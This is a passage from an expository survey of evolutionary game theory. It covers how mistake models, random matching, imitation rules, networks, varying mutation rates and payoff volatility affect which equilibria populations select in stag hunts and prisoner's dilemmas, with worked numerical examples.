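where *L* is the expected loss from a mistake and δ is the weight of the cost of care relative to the payoffs. Suppose a player who slips picks either action with equal probability. The expected loss is then 0.5 at all-stag and 1.5 at all-hare. As care becomes cheap, both mistake rates go to zero, and the rate at all-stag approaches three times the rate at all-hare. This is a fixed multiple, so the mutation count still settles the matter.

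The difference in mistake rates also favours the hare equilibrium, as it did under logit and probit choice. Van Damme and Weibull prove that all mistake rates vanish at the same speed under fairly mild conditions on the effort it takes to avoid mistakes. In an example that violates these conditions, more than one equilibrium can survive in the long run, including the risk-dominant one.

This is a good answer to Bergin and Lipman if mutations are slips. It is less convincing if mutations are experiments by dissatisfied people, because dissatisfaction depends on what people earn now, not on what they would lose by deviating. *The Evolution of Conventions under Condition-Dependent Mistakes* (Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2016) studies this second case. In its model, players make fewer mistakes the more they earned in the previous period. The paper takes this idea from biology, where organisms in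 poor condition have higher mutation rates.

Under this assumption, evolution selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium only if partnerships last. After each round, a pair splits up with probability τ, and people without a partner find a new one at random. Suppose everyone hunts hare and one player tries stag by mistake. In a large population, that player's partner can expect about 4(1 − τ) from stag and 3 from hare, so the partner switches to stag if τ is below 1/4. As pairs break up and re-form, stag can spread to everyone. By the same reasoning, a single mistake is enough to move the population away from all-stag if τ is below 3/4.

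When τ is below 1/4, then, either equilibrium can end with one mistake, and what matters is how rare that mistake is. Stag hunters earn 4 and hare hunters earn 3, so the mistake is rarer at all-stag. The table shows which equilibrium is stochastically stable in our hunt under each assumption about mistakes, for a large population:

| Mistakes are | Pairs split up less than 1/4 of the time | Pairs split up more than 1/4 of the time |
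|---|---|---|
| equally likely everywhere | both | all-hare |
| rarer when they would cost more | all-hare | all-hare |
| rarer after a high payoff | all-stag | all-hare |

If partners change very often, mistakes driven by dissatisfaction can even lead evolution to select a safe equilibrium that is not risk-dominant. A stag hunter who meets a hare hunter gets nothing and becomes more likely to make a mistake, whereas a hare hunter who meets a stag hunter earns the same as before. Mistakes therefore spread more easily among stag hunters. With a hare worth only 1, stag is risk-dominant, but under Bilancini and Boncinelli's condition, evolution can still select hare if people who earn 1 are sufficiently less likely to make mistakes than people who earn 0.

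These results assume that people choose an action before they know whether their partnership will continue. If they know before choosing, a single mistake can spread at any τ below 1, and evolution then selects all-stag if mistakes become rarer after a high payoff.

### How a lucky pair can convert everyone

In the model of Kandori and colleagues, a player's payoff is an average over everyone else in the population, so it doesn't depend on who happens to meet whom. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, instead let players meet in random pairs and then imitate the strategy that earned the most on average in those meetings. As mutations become rare, their model selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium even if the other one is risk-dominant, and the population reaches it relatively fast.

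Miękisz outlines the proof in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*. It is easy to follow with 100 hunters who are randomly paired once per period and all revise their strategies at the same time. Suppose everyone hunts hare and two players switch to stag by mistake. They have a 1 in 99 chance of meeting each other. If they do, stag has an average payoff of 4 and hare has an average of 3. Everyone copies the strategy with the higher average payoff, so the whole population hunts stag in the next period. At a mutation rate of 1%, this happens about once in 535 periods.

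Players who chose a best reply would not follow the lucky pair, because with only two stag hunters in the population, a hare hunter who switched would almost certainly hunt the stag alone. Imitators switch because they look only at what each strategy has just earned, and once they have all switched, stag is the better choice.

Hare hunters cannot get lucky in this way, since they earn 3 whomever they meet. To take over from all-stag, they have to spoil enough hunts to bring the stag hunters' average below 3. Each hare hunter can spoil at most one stag hunter's hunt, so even if no two hare hunters meet, hare earns more on average only when more than a fifth of the population hunts it. Leaving all-stag therefore takes at least 21 mutations, which has a chance of less than one in 10²¹ per period at a mutation rate of 1%.

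In the simulations by Sánchez and colleagues, playing only one game between births made hare win, because successful stag hunters never competed directly with hare hunters. Here they do compete directly, because everyone compares the two strategies' average payoffs across the whole population.

### Population size and the order of limits

The proof requires a large enough population. With four hunters, a single hare hunter is enough to end all-stag, because two of the three stag hunters get 4 and the third gets nothing. Their average is 2.67, less than the hare hunter's 3. Leaving all-hare still takes two mutations, so the population ends up hunting hare. Miękisz gives a general formula for this exception, which can apply to arbitrarily large populations, depending on the payoffs. If the hare is worth 3.9 instead of 3, the exception applies to every population of up to 40.

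A very large population can also work against the payoff-dominant equilibrium, depending on how people revise. One lucky round is enough if everyone revises at once, but if only one player revises at a time, each lucky round converts only one hare hunter, so more are needed. Suppose 40 of the 100 hunters already hunt stag. Stag's average payoff exceeds hare's only if more than 30 of the 40 happen to meet other stag hunters, and on average only about 16 do. In a population of 10,000 with the same share of stag hunters, it is practically impossible for such a large fraction of them to meet each other. Each strategy then earns close to its expected payoff, so the tipping share again determines which one spreads.

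Miękisz proves that with one-at-a-time revision and any fixed, low mutation rate, a large enough population spends nearly all of its time close to the risk-dominant equilibrium. If the population size stays fixed and the mutation rate goes to zero, Robson and Vega-Redondo's result holds instead. Rarer mutations don't make lucky meetings any rarer, so an equilibrium that takes many mutations to leave becomes more and more stable relative to one that takes a few mutations and a lot of luck. Predicting what a real population would do therefore requires knowing both its size and its mutation rate.

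The number of meetings raises the same issue. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2009), in *Random matching in adaptive dynamics*, explain that the payoff-dominant equilibrium is still selected if players meet any finite number of times before they revise, as long as the mutation rate goes to zero first. With ten meetings per period, our two stag hunters would have to meet each other at least eight times, which has a chance of about 5 in 10¹⁵. If mutations are rare enough, this is still more likely than twenty or more mutations at once, but few populations will last long enough for it to matter. At a fixed mutation rate, the risk-dominant equilibrium is normally selected again as the number of meetings grows. Ellison and colleagues also find that in the Moran process, where the population doesn't suddenly switch to whichever strategy is ahead, a little luck in matching has only a small effect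 even when mutations are vanishingly rare.

### Learners who muddle through

In *Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994), luck also enters when players judge their own results. Players meet often enough for their average payoff to reflect the whole population, but individual good or bad luck still affects what they receive. Now and then, a player compares their payoff with a fixed aspiration level. If it falls short, they abandon their strategy and copy someone at random, with a small chance of mutation.

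One mutation is enough to move this population away from an equilibrium where everyone does the same thing. Noisy learning can then take it past the tipping point one player at a time, without further mutations. In Binmore and Samuelson's example, with 100 players, a tipping point of 33 opponents and a mutation rate of one in a thousand, the expected wait is about 300,000 periods, compared with 1.7 × 10⁷² in the model of Kandori and colleagues.

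The population has to pass through every share on the way, so it matters how strongly learning pushes back at each one. Let D_S(x) be the chance that a stag hunter who takes stock gives up when a share *x* of the population hunts stag, and let D_H(x) be the same for a hare hunter. In a large population with rare mutations, all-stag is selected if

∫ ln D_H(x) dx > ∫ ln D_S(x) dx,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

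In the stag hunt, suppose a player's probability of giving up falls linearly from 1 at an average payoff of 0 to 0 at an average payoff of 4. Stag hunters then give up with probability 1 − *x*, and hunters of a hare worth *h* give up with probability 1 − *h*/4. The integral for stag is −1, so all-stag is selected when *h* is below 4(1 − 1/e), or about 2.53. Hare is risk-dominant when *h* exceeds 2. Between 2 and 2.53, noisy learners still end up hunting stag, because hardly anyone near all-stag is dissatisfied and that equilibrium is very hard to leave. All-hare is still selected in our usual example, where *h* is 3.

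### Signals, towns and neighbours

In all the models so far, stag hunters come together only through luck or mistakes. *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson 1990) describes how they could instead find each other directly. A mutant carries a signal, which Robson calls the secret handshake, that doesn't lower its payoff. The mutant hunts stag with anyone who gives the signal and hare with everyone else. If such mutants make up a share *s* of an all-hare population, they earn 3 + *s* on average and everyone else earns 3. The mutants earn more however small *s* is, so they can spread without first reaching a tipping share.

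The signal works only while nobody abuses it. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutants who cooperate with each other and defect against the rest also spread at first, since they earn 3 together instead of 1. But then a player who gives the signal and defects gets 5, and cooperation collapses. Robson therefore finds only a temporary gain there, although he thinks the signal makes cooperation all but inevitable if the dilemma is repeated. A stag hunt offers no such reward for cheating. But Oechssler (1993), in *Competition Among Conventions*, objects that the original population may include hare hunters who happen to give the signal. Signalling doesn't lower their payoff, so they have no reason to stop, and getting rid of them may take a long time and many mutations.

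Oechssler's model relies on movement between towns instead. Players meet only people from their own town, but occasionally they can choose a new town and a new action, picking the pair with the highest current payoff. Suppose everyone in one town hunts stag and everyone in another hunts hare. A hare hunter who stays put has no reason to switch, but moving to the stag town and hunting stag raises their payoff from 3 to 4. Hare hunters therefore move when they get the chance, and the whole population ends up hunting stag without any mutations, even if the stag town starts with 1% of the population.

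The main assumption is that a stag town already exists, so the model explains how a good convention spreads but not how it starts. People must also be able to move fairly freely. Bilancini and Boncinelli cite models in which limits on mobility let different conventions persist in different places.

Stag can spread even among players who stay where they are, if they imitate successful neighbours. On Ellison's circle, hare spreads from two adjacent players when everyone plays best replies. Suppose instead that each hunter plays with one neighbour on either side, sees the average payoffs of the two nearest players on either side, and copies whoever earned the most. If three adjacent players hunt stag in a population of hare hunters, the middle one averages 4 and the outer two average 2. The hare hunters next to the group can see the middle player, so they switch to stag, and the group grows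 by one on each side. If they could see only their immediate neighbours, they would see an outer stag hunter averaging 2 and stay with hare.

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), in *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, cite a theorem that extends this to a large class of networks, where the payoff-dominant equilibrium wins if players can see beyond those they play with. To find out what happens more generally, they ran about 1.12 million simulations on circles of 20 to 60 players, varying how many neighbours players interacted with and observed, how often they played, and how often they made mistakes. The payoff-dominant action had a payoff of 1 against itself and 0 otherwise, and the risk-dominant action had a payoff of 0.7 against itself and 0.5 otherwise.

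Coordination on the payoff-dominant action was less common when people had more neighbours to play with or played with them more often. It was more common when networks were large relative to the neighbourhoods and when people could observe more of the others. On the circle, if everyone plays with ten people on each side, a stag hunter gets the full payoff of 4 only in the middle of at least 21 stag hunters in a row. Smaller groups have no member earning 4 for others to copy, which may be why having more neighbours makes coordination less common. Some theorems depend on the exact rules for breaking ties and for who revises when, but these rules made little difference in the simulations.

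### When everyone's mutation rate changes

Most of these models keep the mutation rate constant. Robles (1998), in *Evolution with Changing Mutation Rates*, considers rates that decline to zero, as they might if people gain experience. The usual prediction still holds if the population never gets permanently stuck in one equilibrium, but this condition becomes harder to meet as the population grows. For example, if the mutation rate of 100 stag hunters falls like 1/*t*, the chance of the 25 simultaneous mutations needed to leave the all-stag equilibrium falls like 1/*t*²⁵, so the population may well never leave it.

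The mutation rate can also vary over time. Houba and Tieman (2001), in *Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Time-Varying Mutation Rates in Coordination Games*, distinguish shocks to each individual's rate from shocks that everyone shares. Individual shocks don't affect which equilibrium is selected, because when each player's rate varies independently, the chance that a given player mutates is the average rate and mutations remain independent. Shared shocks work against selection of the risk-dominant equilibrium.

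They do so because the more mutations it takes to leave an equilibrium, the more a period of high mutation raises the chance of leaving it. When the mutation rate doubles, the chance of four simultaneous mutations rises about 16-fold, and the chance of seven rises about 128-fold. Tieman and Houba (1998), in *A Note on Varying Mutation Rates in 2×2 Coordination Games*, calculate the effect for a game identical to the dormitory with ten students. In each period, everyone's mutation rate is either 1/50 or 1/200, with equal probability. The population spends 4.76 millionths of its time with the worse machine, compared with 1.15 millionths under a constant rate of 1/80, the average of the two.

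In the dormitory, the risk-dominant machine is also the better one, so the shared shocks there favour the worse equilibrium. In the stag hunt they favour stag, but not by nearly enough to make all-stag more likely than all-hare. If the mutation rate of all 100 hunters is 2% in half of the periods and zero in the rest, instead of a constant 1%, the odds of all-stag relative to all-hare rise from about one in 10¹⁰⁰ to about one in 10⁸⁵. In the 1998 model, the effect of shared shocks also disappears as all the possible mutation rates go to zero. The 2001 paper gives a condition under which the effect persists and keeps the population from settling on a single equilibrium with certainty.

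## How does variance in payoffs change the long-run growth of a strategy?

Shocks shared by a whole group matter much more when they affect payoffs than when they affect mutation rates. In the biological models, a payoff is a growth rate, which compounds from year to year. Variance lowers compound growth even when the average payoff stays the same. So if two strategies spread by reproduction and have the same average payoff, the one with the less variable payoff takes over in the long run.

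### Geometric mean growth

Suppose the users of a strategy multiply by 1.5 in a good year and by 0.6 in a bad year, and both kinds of year are equally likely. A good year and a bad year together multiply their number by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the group typically shrinks by a tenth every two years, even though the average factor is 1.05. The geometric mean growth factor is the constant factor that would give the same long-run result, which here is √0.9, or about 0.949. In general, it is the product of the possible factors, each raised to the power of its probability. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2014) point out in *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks* that the geometric mean almost surely determines long-run growth, whatever the average factor is.

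The average factor correctly gives the group's expected size, which after 100 years is about 130 times the starting size. But with 50 good years and 50 bad ones, the group shrinks to 0.5% of its starting size. It needs at least 56 good years to end larger than it started, and the chance of that is about 14%. The expected size is so large because of a few extremely lucky histories. Mertikopoulos and Viossat compare this to gambler's ruin.

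If users of a second strategy exactly replace themselves every year, the volatile strategy's share of the population almost surely goes to zero, even though its users have more expected offspring each year (1.05 versus 1).

### The penalty of half the variance

A group that grows by 10% one year and shrinks by 10% the next ends up at 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of its original size, a loss of about half a percent a year. Its growth rate has an average of zero and a variance of 0.1² = 0.01, so the yearly loss is about half the variance.

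The same holds more generally because logarithms of growth factors add up over time, and for a small growth rate *r*,

ln(1 + r) ≈ r − r²/2.

If *r* has mean μ and variance σ², the average of the right-hand side is about μ − σ²/2. (The average of *r*² is σ² + μ², but μ² is negligible when periods are short.) In the example with factors of 1.5 and 0.6, μ is 0.05 and σ² is 0.2025, so the approximate long-run growth rate is −0.051, close to the exact rate of −0.053.

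In continuous time the penalty is exact. The usual model of the shocks is a Wiener process *W*, a random path whose changes over separate stretches of time are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance equal to the length of the stretch. If *Z* people use a strategy with payoff *u* and shocks of size σ, then

dZ = Z(u dt + σ dW), and therefore d ln Z = (u − σ²/2) dt + σ dW.

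The second equation follows from Itô's formula, the chain rule for random processes. Over a long time *T*, the shocks add up to on the order of σ√*T*, which is small next to (*u* − σ²/2)*T*, so the long-run growth rate is *u* − σ²/2.

### Individual luck and shared shocks

This penalty applies only to variance in the growth of the whole group. Delesse (2016), in *Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, splits each individual's payoff into an expected part, a shock specific to that individual and a shock shared by everyone using the strategy. Averaging over a large group nearly cancels the individual shocks but leaves the shared shock unchanged.

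Suppose 10,000 individuals each draw their own factor of 1.5 or 0.6 every year. The group as a whole then multiplies by 1.05, give or take 0.0045. This variance lowers its long-run growth rate by only about 0.00001, so the group grows by almost 5% a year. If all 10,000 share the same good and bad years, the group shrinks by about 5% a year, even though each individual's odds are the same.

Mertikopoulos and Viossat give an example from the economist Theodore Bergstrom, about squirrels that store either many nuts or few. Squirrels that store many are more likely to survive a long winter but are more exposed to predators while gathering. A hawk catches one squirrel at a time, whereas a long winter hurts all the squirrels with few nuts at once. Robson and Samuelson (2019) use the same distinction between individual and shared risk in *Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*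 to study how evolution shapes preferences.

### The replicator equation with aggregate shocks

Foster and Young's model of 1990 added random shocks directly to the shares of the population. As Delesse explains, a share could then become negative, and they needed an extra term to prevent it. Fudenberg and Harris (1992), in *Evolutionary dynamics with aggregate shocks*, avoided the problem by letting the shocks hit the growth of each group instead. The number of people using strategy *i* follows

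dZᵢ = Zᵢ(uᵢ dt + σᵢ dWᵢ),

where *uᵢ* is the strategy's expected payoff at the current shares, and different strategies receive independent shocks. The shares follow from the numbers. Cabrales (2000), in *Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, adds background births and deaths that depend on the total population, which can keep it from exploding. They are the same for every strategy, so they don't affect the shares.

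Each strategy's logarithm grows at its payoff minus half its variance, so the ratio between two strategies changes according to

d ln(Zᵢ/Zⱼ) = [(uᵢ − σᵢ²/2) − (uⱼ − σⱼ²/2)] dt + σᵢ dWᵢ − σⱼ dWⱼ.

Hofbauer and Imhof (2009), in *Time averages, recurrence and transience in the stochastic replicator dynamics*, use a modified game that subtracts σᵢ²/2 from every payoff to strategy *i*. For games with two strategies, they prove that a mixed population has a positive chance of converging to all-*i* only if all-*i* is a strict equilibrium of the modified game. If it is, the probability of converging to all-*i* approaches one as the population's starting point approaches all-*i*.

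Imhof (2005), in *The long-run behavior of the stochastic replicator dynamics*, had an earlier version of this result, which guaranteed stability only if the equilibrium strategy's advantage exceeded its own variance. If stag and hare both have a variance of 5, that condition fails for both equilibria of the stag hunt. The later theorem shows that both are nevertheless stable, since the two penalties are equal and cancel. Volatility thus changes the equilibria only if one strategy is more volatile than the other. (These models give each strategy a single shock; shocks to single entries of the payoff matrix make a strategy's variance depend on what others do.)

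The penalty also depends on what the payoffs measure. Hofbauer and Imhof note that it disappears under the Stratonovich convention for noise, the main alternative to Itô's. That convention in effect adds σ²/2 to the average growth rate, so the payoffs in the table are already long-run rates, and more variance raises the average. Here, volatility means more variance at the same average payoff, so the penalty applies.

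### The stag hunt with volatile payoffs

Let σ_S² be the variance of stag hunters' payoff and σ_H² that of hare hunters' payoff. In the modified game, stag yields 4*x* − σ_S²/2 when a share *x* of the population hunts stag, and hare yields 3 − σ_H²/2. They are equal at the new tipping share,

x* = (3 − (σ_H² − σ_S²)/2) / 4.

| Hare's variance minus stag's | Tipping share | Strict equilibria of the modified game |
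|---|---|---|
| −2 or less | 1 or more | all-hare |
| 0 | 3/4 | both, with hare risk-dominant |
| 2 | 1/2 | both, with neither risk-dominant |
| 4 | 1/4 | both, with stag risk-dominant |
| 6 or more | 0 or less | all-stag |

Volatility in the payoff from hunting either animal therefore favours hunting the other. Stag becomes risk-dominant once hare's variance exceeds stag's by more than 2, and all-stag stops being a strict equilibrium when stag's variance exceeds hare's by 2. Stag hunting seems more likely to be volatile, and if it is, the variance penalty works against cooperation. Reducing a strategy's variance, for example by pooling food, helps it in the same way as raising its average payoff.

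A difference of 2 in variance is large if each payoff point adds 100% a year to the growth rate, but games usually have a smaller effect on growth. Suppose instead that each point adds 1% a year, so that stag hunters who always find a partner grow at 4% on average and hare hunters at a constant 3%. Stag then stops being an equilibrium when the standard deviation of stag hunters' yearly growth exceeds about 14 percentage points, since half of 0.14² is about 0.01.

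With shocks, a population's starting basin of attraction no longer determines where it ends up. Hofbauer and Imhof show that when the modified game has two strict equilibria, a population without mutation still ends up at one of them, but neither is certain from any mixed starting point. If stag and hare each have a variance of 1, the chance of reaching all-stag from a share *x* of stag hunters is *x*³. A population with 80% stag hunters, which would always reach all-stag without shocks, does so only 51% of the time. One with 50% stag hunters gets there 12.5% of the time instead of never. With variances of 0.01, the chance from 80% is about 99%.

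### When shocks and mutations both become rare

Without mutation, the outcome depends on the starting point and on chance, and the process may not have a unique long-run distribution. Fudenberg and Harris add mutation, which guarantees one. As the mutation rate and the variance of the shocks go to zero, the distribution concentrates on the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in our stag hunt is everyone hunting hare.

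This agrees with the mutation counts of Kandori and colleagues, but the mechanism is different. Near all-hare, mutation keeps a small share of stag hunters alive, roughly proportional to the mutation rate ε. Stag hunting catches on only if a run of good luck multiplies that share many times over while stag hunters earn 3 less than hare hunters. Near all-stag, the few hare hunters need similar luck but earn only 1 less than stag hunters. The chance of overcoming a disadvantage *m* is of the order of ε^(2*m*/*s*²), where *s*² is the sum of the two variances. If *s*² is 1, the chance is of the order of ε⁶ for leaving all-hare and ε² for leaving all-stag.

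If the variances stay fixed while the mutation rate goes to zero, the disadvantages in the modified game determine the long-run outcome. The population then spends nearly all its time at all-stag if hare's variance exceeds stag's by more than 2, as in the table. Fudenberg and Harris's result for vanishing shocks is consistent with this, because the penalty vanishes along with the shocks and leaves the original game. Their result depends on the replicator equation, and other underlying dynamics can give a different answer.

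With more than two players, aggregate shocks and mutations can select different equilibria. Cabrales shows this with a game in which people choose high or low effort and the group's output depends on the lowest effort. A stag hunt that needs all ten members of a group has the same structure. If the stag is worth 4 to each hunter and the hare 1, stag hunters earn 4*x*⁹ on average, where *x* is the share of the population hunting stag, so the tipping share is about 86%. The population needs mutations in about 86% of its members to leave all-hare but only 14% to leave all-stag, so mutation counting selects all-hare.

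Rare aggregate shocks select all-stag instead. A lone stag hunter among hare hunters earns 1 less than they do, whereas a lone hare hunter among stag hunters earns 3 less. Cabrales explains that the hardest part of a transition is getting the first few people to abandon a popular strategy, because a strategy that hardly anyone uses is rarely imitated. The outcome therefore depends mainly on how badly a strategy does when it is very rare, and hardly at all on the tipping share. In a two-player game, payoffs change linearly with the shares, so both methods give the same answer.

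### The prisoner's dilemma with volatile payoffs

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defectors earn 1 + *x* more than cooperators when a share *x* of the population cooperates. Let

D = (σ_D² − σ_C²)/2

be the extra penalty on defectors, whose payoff has variance σ_D², compared with cooperators, whose payoff has variance σ_C². The defectors' advantage in the modified game is 1 + *x* − D, which leads to three outcomes:

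- If D is below 1, defection has the advantage at every *x*, and cooperators almost surely disappear.
- If D is between 1 and 2, cooperators gain ground when they are rare and defectors gain ground when they are rare, so both persist.
- If D is above 2, cooperation has the advantage at every *x*, and defectors almost surely disappear.

Imhof worked out the last case and suggested that random shocks may explain the spread of cooperation. When D is above 2, each defector still has more expected offspring than each cooperator at every moment. But the defectors' expected number depends on rare, lucky histories, as with the factors of 1.5 and 0.6, and their share shrinks in a typical history.

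When D is between 1 and 2, cooperators and defectors both persist, but their shares can fluctuate widely. Hofbauer and Imhof show that the cooperators' share averages D − 1 over time, so at D = 1.5 it averages one half. If defectors then have a variance of 3 and cooperators almost none, Hofbauer and Imhof's formula implies that the cooperators' share is below 10% about 27% of the time and above 90% another 27% of the time.

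Imhof calls it reasonable that cooperation wins, because mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection. But the condition D > 2 depends only on the difference between defectors' and cooperators' payoffs against the same opponents, and on how much those payoffs vary. A sufficiently steady strategy would spread in the same way even if everyone were worse off using it. If cooperation is the more volatile strategy, D is negative and cooperators disappear even faster.

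Cabrales reaches a similar conclusion for games with any number of players and strategies. A strictly dominated strategy, one that always has a lower payoff than some alternative, is certain to disappear only if the shocks are small enough. The smaller its disadvantage, the smaller the shocks have to be.

### Does it matter how strategies spread?

These results assume that people inherit their strategies. Mertikopoulos and Viossat ask what happens if people imitate success instead. Each person occasionally looks at someone picked at random and copies their strategy with a probability that rises in proportion to its current payoff, including shocks. Without shocks, this also leads to the replicator equation. Mertikopoulos and Viossat credit the economist Karl Schlag with another rule, in which people copy only those who earn more. This rule gives the same equation as imitation of success,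 even with shocks.

With shocks, reproduction and imitation no longer give the same results. Under imitation, a shock changes the strategies' shares directly, and no share can exceed one. If all strategies have the same average payoff, each strategy's expected share therefore stays constant, however volatile its payoff is. Eventually one strategy takes over, and each strategy's chance of doing so equals its initial share. Under reproduction, the most volatile strategies would almost surely disappear.

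Noise under imitation helps whichever strategy is already common. If 10% of the population uses a strategy and a good shock raises its share to 14.5%, an equally large bad shock then lowers it to 8.3%. If the bad shock comes first, the share ends at 8.1%. A strategy that starts at 90% ends at about 92% with the shocks in either order.

A state in which everyone uses one strategy is therefore stable if a rival's payoff advantage there is less than half the sum of the two variances. Strict equilibria of the original game always meet this condition, so in the stag hunt both all-stag and all-hare remain stable at any level of noise. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-defect is always stable, and all-cooperate also becomes stable when the variances add up to more than 4. Variance in the cooperators' payoffs and variance in the defectors' payoffs count equally toward this total.

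Cabrales had already found a similar difference between inheritance and learning. In his learning model, people whose payoff falls below an acceptable level copy someone at random, and the resulting equation lacks the variance term that appears under reproduction. The missing term made little difference to his results, but he warned that modeling choices that are harmless without shocks can matter when shocks are included.

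The effect of noise disappears if people have long memories. Mertikopoulos and Viossat also study imitation based on cumulative payoffs, where people compare each strategy's total earnings since the beginning. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the defectors' payoff has a standard deviation of 3 and the cooperators' payoff hardly varies. After 100 periods, defection is ahead by at least 100 on average, while the shocks add up to about 30 in either direction. After 10,000 periods, the average lead is at least 10,000 and the shocks add up to about 300. Strictly dominated strategies therefore almost surely disappear, whatever the variance, and strict equilibria of the original game attract populations that start close enough to them.

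The next table compares the three rules without mutation. In the prisoner's dilemma, only the defectors' payoff is volatile, and in the stag hunt, only the stag hunters' payoff is. The standard deviation is 3 in both games.

| How strategies spread | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | all cooperate | all hunt hare |
| Imitation of current success | either, depending on luck and the start | either, depending on luck and the start |
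| Imitation of cumulative success | all defect | either, with a nearby start making it likely |

If people imitate those who are currently successful, a population that starts the prisoner's dilemma with 50% cooperators has about a 26% chance of ending up with everyone cooperating. If it starts with 90% cooperators, the chance is about 69%. With the same volatile payoffs, cooperation would be almost certain if strategies spread through reproduction, and impossible in the long run if people compared cumulative payoffs.

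## Can fluctuating payoffs turn a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt into a different game?

When payoffs vary over time, a population can behave as if it were playing a different game with constant payoffs. With enough noise, cooperators and defectors can coexist in a prisoner's dilemma, and both equilibria of a stag hunt can become unstable. Which strategy benefits from the noise depends on the model. Volatile hare payoffs favour stag hunting when strategies spread by reproduction and shocks affect everyone's growth at once, but they eliminate stag hunting in a model that looks very similar.

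### Coexistence with unequal payoffs

In *Unfair and Anomalous Evolutionary Dynamics from Fluctuating Payoffs*, Stollmeier and Nagler (2018) use a replicator equation with separate generations. In each generation, a strategy's share is multiplied by its payoff divided by the population's average payoff. Payoffs include a background fitness, usually 10, which keeps them positive.

If payoffs are constant, two strategies can coexist only if they earn the same, because otherwise the better one would take over. If payoffs fluctuate, the two strategies' payoffs must have equal geometric means instead. For small fluctuations, the geometric mean is roughly the average minus the variance divided by twice the average, which is another form of the half-variance penalty. So when two strategies coexist, the more volatile one earns more on average.

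Suppose cooperators earn 12 in every generation and defectors alternate between 9 and 16. Both payoffs have a geometric mean of 12, so neither strategy outgrows the other over time, but defectors earn 12.5 on average. Stollmeier and Nagler call such a state unfair.

One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, in which only the payoff for mutual defection fluctuates. It alternates between 2 + σ and 2 − σ. When nearly everyone defects, a cooperator earns 11 with the background fitness included, and defectors alternate between 12 + σ and 12 − σ. Over two generations, the cooperators' share grows by a factor of

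11² / (144 − σ²),

which is greater than 1 if σ is above √23, or about 4.8. Cooperators can then always invade a population of defectors. Defectors can still invade a population of cooperators, since they earn 14 there and cooperators earn 13. Both types therefore persist.

In a hawk-dove game, hawks fight over a resource and doves share it, and each type does better when it is rare. If the resource always adds 1 to a player's payoff and an injury always subtracts 1.5, two thirds of the population end up as hawks. Stollmeier and Nagler show that large enough fluctuations in these two amounts can make doves the majority, even though the averages stay the same.

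Noise can also turn a game of the hawk-dove type into a prisoner's dilemma. In another example, a cooperator earns 1.1 against a cooperator and 0.8 against a defector, while a defector earns 2 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector. Only the cooperators' payoffs fluctuate. When their payoff against defectors swings by more than about 4.07 in each direction, all-defect becomes stable alongside the mixed state. Above about 6.4, the mixed state disappears. Cooperators who die out at that point can't return until the swings fall below about 4.07.

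For a stag hunt, Stollmeier and Nagler use payoffs of 4 and 1 for stag and 3 and 2 for hare, so the tipping share is one half. The payoffs when both players hunt stag and when both hunt hare rise and fall by σ in the same generations. By the same growth-factor calculation as before, an even mix becomes stable when σ exceeds 4.1, all-hare becomes unstable at 4.8, and all-stag becomes unstable at 5.2. Between 4.1 and 4.8, the population has three stable states, which no two-strategy game with constant payoffs has under the replicator equation.

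Stollmeier and Nagler got much the same results with random payoffs as with alternating payoffs of the same variance, so the exact pattern of the noise matters little. The results depend much more on which payoffs change together. If each shock changes what both strategies earn against a given opponent by the same amount, the mixed state stays where it was.

### Strategies that hedge

Stollmeier and Nagler point out that an unfair state may not survive mutation, since a mutant could do better by hedging its bets. Li, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Noise-induced stochastic Nash equilibrium*, study a model in which players can hedge by using a mixed strategy, such as hunting stag 80% of the time. A strategy is a stochastic Nash equilibrium if no other strategy has a higher geometric mean payoff against it, and a strong one if every other strategy has a lower geometric mean payoff against it.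 Rare mutants almost never invade a population that uses a strong equilibrium strategy.

In their example, hunting hare always yields 4, while hunting stag together yields 10 in a good generation and 0 in a bad one. Everyone also gets an extra 0.01 so that no payoff is zero. The average payoffs form a stag hunt whenever more than 40% of generations are good. But everyone hunting stag is a stochastic Nash equilibrium only if more than about 99.85% of generations are good, because pure stag hunters have almost no offspring in a bad generation.

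Suppose 90% of generations are good. If everyone hunts stag 80% of the time, they earn about 7.2 in a good generation and 0.8 in a bad one, for a geometric mean of 5.8. In this population, always hunting stag has a geometric mean of 4.1, and always hunting hare has a geometric mean of 4. Hunting stag 80% of the time is therefore a strong equilibrium. Hunting stag half of the time and always hunting hare are also strong equilibria.

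In a game with constant payoffs, a mixed strategy is never a strict equilibrium, because the actions in the mix must all earn the same against it. Here the mix does strictly better than either action alone because it earns something in every generation. The mixed equilibria exist only if at least 86.5% of generations are good. Li and colleagues ran simulations in which random mutant strategies kept appearing, and the results matched these predictions.

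### A pull towards an even mix

Wang and colleagues' 2025 model of noisy environments is based on the Moran process, in which a birth can also represent a person copying someone else's behaviour. At each step, a single random shock affects everyone's payoffs. Fitness is exp(*s* × payoff), where *s* is the strength of selection.

In a large population, the share *x* of cooperators follows

dx/dt = s x(1 − x) [π_C − π_D + (1/2 − x)(σ_C − σ_D)²].

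Here π_C and π_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors at the current share, so without the last term this is the ordinary replicator equation. σ_C and σ_D measure how strongly the shock moves each group's payoff. They are in rescaled units, and the actual standard deviations are larger by a factor of 1/√*s*.

The last term raises the share of cooperators when that share is below one half and lowers it when the share is above one half. The term contains the square of a difference, so it doesn't matter which strategy is more volatile. If a shock moves both groups' payoffs equally, the term is zero.

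This pull arises because a rare strategy gains more from a good shock than it loses from a bad one, while a common strategy loses more than it gains. Suppose a shock either doubles or halves the cooperators' fitness relative to the defectors', with equal probability. If 10% of the population cooperates, the chance that the next parent is a cooperator is 18.2% after a good shock and 5.3% after a bad one. The average is 11.7%, which is more than 10%. If 90% cooperate, the chances are 94.7% and 81.8%, and the average is 88.3%, which is less than 90%.

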